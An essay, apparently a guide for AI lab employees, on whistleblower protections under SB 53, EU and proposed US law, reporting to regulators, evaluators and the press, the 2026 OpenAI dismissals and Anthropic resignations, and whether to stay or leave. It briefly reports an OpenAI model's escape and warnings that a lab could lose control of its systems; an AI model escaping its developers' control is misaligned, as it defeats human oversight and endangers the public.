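The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard across the United States and also cover reports of dangers to national security. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as to the government, and would stop companies from forcing disputes over these protections into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. The amendment was still a proposal in late August.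 Before relying on these protections, an employee should ask a lawyer whether the final defence bill includes them.

A federal law could also remove whistleblower protections. The bill that three senators were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws, and anyone drafting such a bill could easily overlook the whistleblower sections of SB 53.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and, as LawAI notes, members of the whistleblower's family. Family coverage matters because couples in the field often work at rival labs. The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice counts loss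 of control among these risks, so a company that ignores it may be breaching the Act.

EU law would probably do little to help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law has long protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law.

| Law | Whom it protects | Protects reports of a danger that breaks no law? |
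|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | No |
| SB 53's extra protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
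| EU directive | Employees, contractors and relatives | No, but the AI Act makes more dangers into breaches |

### Going to a regulator

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, which nobody inside the company can do. An employee in California would most obviously report to the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline. SB 53 also protects reports to federal authorities, but LawAI notes that none has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change anything.

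Regulators have more influence when a company needs something from them. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's plan to free itself from its nonprofit's control. OpenAI had to satisfy both officials before it could restructure. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after discussions with the attorneys general. The former employees were only a few of the many people who had opposed the plan.

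Stock market listings may create another such opportunity. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and OpenAI is preparing one. A company that misleads investors about a serious danger may be breaking securities law, and federal law already protects people who report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who notices that their company's prospectus contradicts its internal reports should talk to a lawyer about the discrepancy.

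A report to any regulator should be short enough for an official without technical training to follow. It should also name the records to demand and the person who keeps them, so that officials can get the documents themselves and the employee doesn't have to copy them.

### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's October dismissals

An outside evaluator such as METR can tell whether a technical worry is serious, which an attorney general's office often can't. But evaluators have no power over a lab, and SB 53 doesn't list them among those an employee may safely report to.

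On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). It didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

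A week later, the three denied misconduct in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

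OpenAI said the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, ABC News reported. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But staff who talk to evaluators as part of their job need to know what they may share, and OpenAI hasn't made that clear in its public statements.

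The dismissals could considerably hinder future investigations, even if they were justified. METR's investigators depended on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand the Hugging Face incident. If researchers now clear what they say with a lawyer first, the next investigators will learn less from them.

Employees who work with an evaluator can protect themselves by getting written permission that names the evaluator, the kinds of material they may share and the date the permission ends. If a case isn't clearly covered, they should ask again in writing. Asking is tedious, and some requests will get no answer, but the three researchers' dispute would have been much simpler if they'd had such a document. An employee without permission can still suggest what an evaluator should ask the company for, if the suggestion reveals nothing confidential.

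### The press, and the "Right to Warn"

Newspapers can reach many people at once, including directors who have ignored a complaint, and they can report a danger even when no law has been broken. But employees have the least legal protection when they talk to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. The EU directive does in some cases, mainly if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. A reporter will want documents, which an employee usually has no right to share, and the employee won't control which part of the story the reporter emphasises. Someone who still wants to talk should see a lawyer first, say only what they lawfully can, and never use a work phone or computer to do it.

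The best-known dispute over money involved Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and he refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned. Press coverage of these agreements then led OpenAI to back down. Altman said that he had been embarrassed to learn of the equity clause and that the company had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even if so, the threat could still have kept people quiet. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade departing employees to mention that it existed.

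In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks weren't yet illegal. They asked the companies to stop punishing criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

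SB 53 later granted a small part of what the letter requested. Large developers must now have an anonymous reporting channel, and no developer may use a contract to prevent reports that the law protects. The law doesn't require a channel to an independent organisation, protect employees who go public, or address companies that take back equity. The letter probably helped put the subject on legislators' agenda, but they left out the requests that would have burdened the labs most.

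Employees should read their contracts for clauses about equity, criticism and secrecy before a dispute starts. If a company offers them money to sign an agreement on their last day, they should have a lawyer read it first. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed from its ethical AI team, told the same Senate committee that "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". Having a few months of savings and a lawyer to call makes that position somewhat easier.

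### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

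Researchers had left with similar warnings before. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike criticised it for putting too little effort into safety. OpenAI replied that it was willing to delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could publish.

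In 2026, by contrast, two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, answered within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He added that Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on the way to having one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios.

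Their support made the warning much harder to dismiss as a complaint from someone with a grudge. Hubinger also corrected it slightly, since Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly and Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best. People who stay can say such things only if their employer tolerates it. Anthropic apparently did, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

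On 11 September Joe Benton explained why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. He had managed its work on scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He thought companies were underinvesting in safety and that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", as The New Indian Express's *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reports. He wanted to work on public awareness and safeguards from outside.

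Coxon and Benton described their general view of the race and revealed little about particular projects. This kept their legal risk fairly low, but it also meant nobody could check their warnings. Axios had already called the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks "impossible to validate or appraise". An employee who leaves with a specific finding should normally take it to a regulator and keep their public statement general.

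### What the warnings changed

Public resignations have changed press coverage a great deal. X counted more than 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Few position papers by small groups have reached a thousandth of that audience. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York City's council asked him to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

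The resignations' effect on the companies is much less certain. Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for a slower pace and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. But he gave other reasons, and the essay probably took more than four days to write and get approved. He may have published it sooner because of the resignations. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The escape of one of its models on 20 September is a better explanation for the pause than a former colleague's post.

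The law barely changed. The News International credits Coxon with bringing Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune together on a bill, but they could hardly have agreed its main terms in four days. Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month. California's governor signed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed them. The White House accord at the end of the month relied on voluntary commitments.

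The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" had already drawn attention to the same fears, and the summer's incidents had made them concrete. So the resignations probably just brought an existing argument to many more people. That could still matter later if some of them vote on it or write to a legislator. But someone who resigns expecting a law within the month will almost certainly be disappointed. Few will reach as many people as Coxon did, and each further resignation is less surprising than the last.

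### Staying or leaving

Buck Shlegeris, who imagined ten worried employees inside a careless lab, usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic in early 2025, because so many people there would try to implement reasonable safeguards that one more made much less difference. He thought it might still be a good place to do research that other labs could use.

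A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the influence of a lab's safety staff grows with the logarithm of their number, so that going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. Losing one of 10 people then reduces that influence by ln(10/9) ≈ 0.105, while losing one of 200 reduces it by ln(200/199) ≈ 0.005, about a twenty-first as much. The assumption is crude, and a team of 200 may have one member whom nobody could replace. But the calculation suggests that the labs where safety staff are most frustrated are often those where each of them matters most.

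Most of the former employees Shlegeris had talked to didn't leave in protest. They found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, and most never criticised the company directly. Readers of *Ten people on the inside* disputed this, and one counted about six people who had openly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another, who had left OpenAI, wrote that he had gone partly because he thought its leaders untrustworthy, not because of particular safety policies. If policies had been the reason, he wrote, he would first have found out what security measures the company had and made specific objections. That is a sensible first step for anyone considering resigning over a policy.

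Others think that safety staff do harm by staying, because their presence makes a dangerous race look responsible. A lab can point to its safety team when it recruits idealistic engineers or argues against stricter laws, even if it seldom follows the team's advice. Researchers who stay because they think somebody worse would take the job are reasoning much like the companies, which keep racing because each thinks its rivals would be less careful. Critics add that the public would notice if the whole field stopped recommending jobs at labs, but not if one person turned down a job.

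The argument that staying lends a lab credibility has some force, but it applies more to some employees than to others. A well-known scientist who appears in a lab's advertisements lends it a good deal of credibility, while an engineer who makes its logs tamper-evident lends it almost none and does work that is useful whatever anyone thinks of the company. One person leaving quietly from a safety staff of 200 also takes away very little credibility, so people who resign for this reason should do it publicly or in a group.

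Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs without doing much to make their employer look responsible. They said publicly that it had no plan for the problem they were working on, which a lab can hardly advertise. More safety staff should probably do the same where their contracts and managers allow it, and if a manager refused, they would learn something about the company.

Leaving is also hard to reverse, because someone who resigns loses access to the systems at once and can seldom return. This favours waiting, since an employee who stays can still resign later, but they can keep putting it off as they get used to things that would have alarmed them a year before. It helps to write down now what would justify leaving, and to give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask about it every six months. The list might include being asked to sign a safety report one believes to be false,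 losing access to the records one is supposed to check, or a year in which the safety team's findings changed none of the company's decisions.
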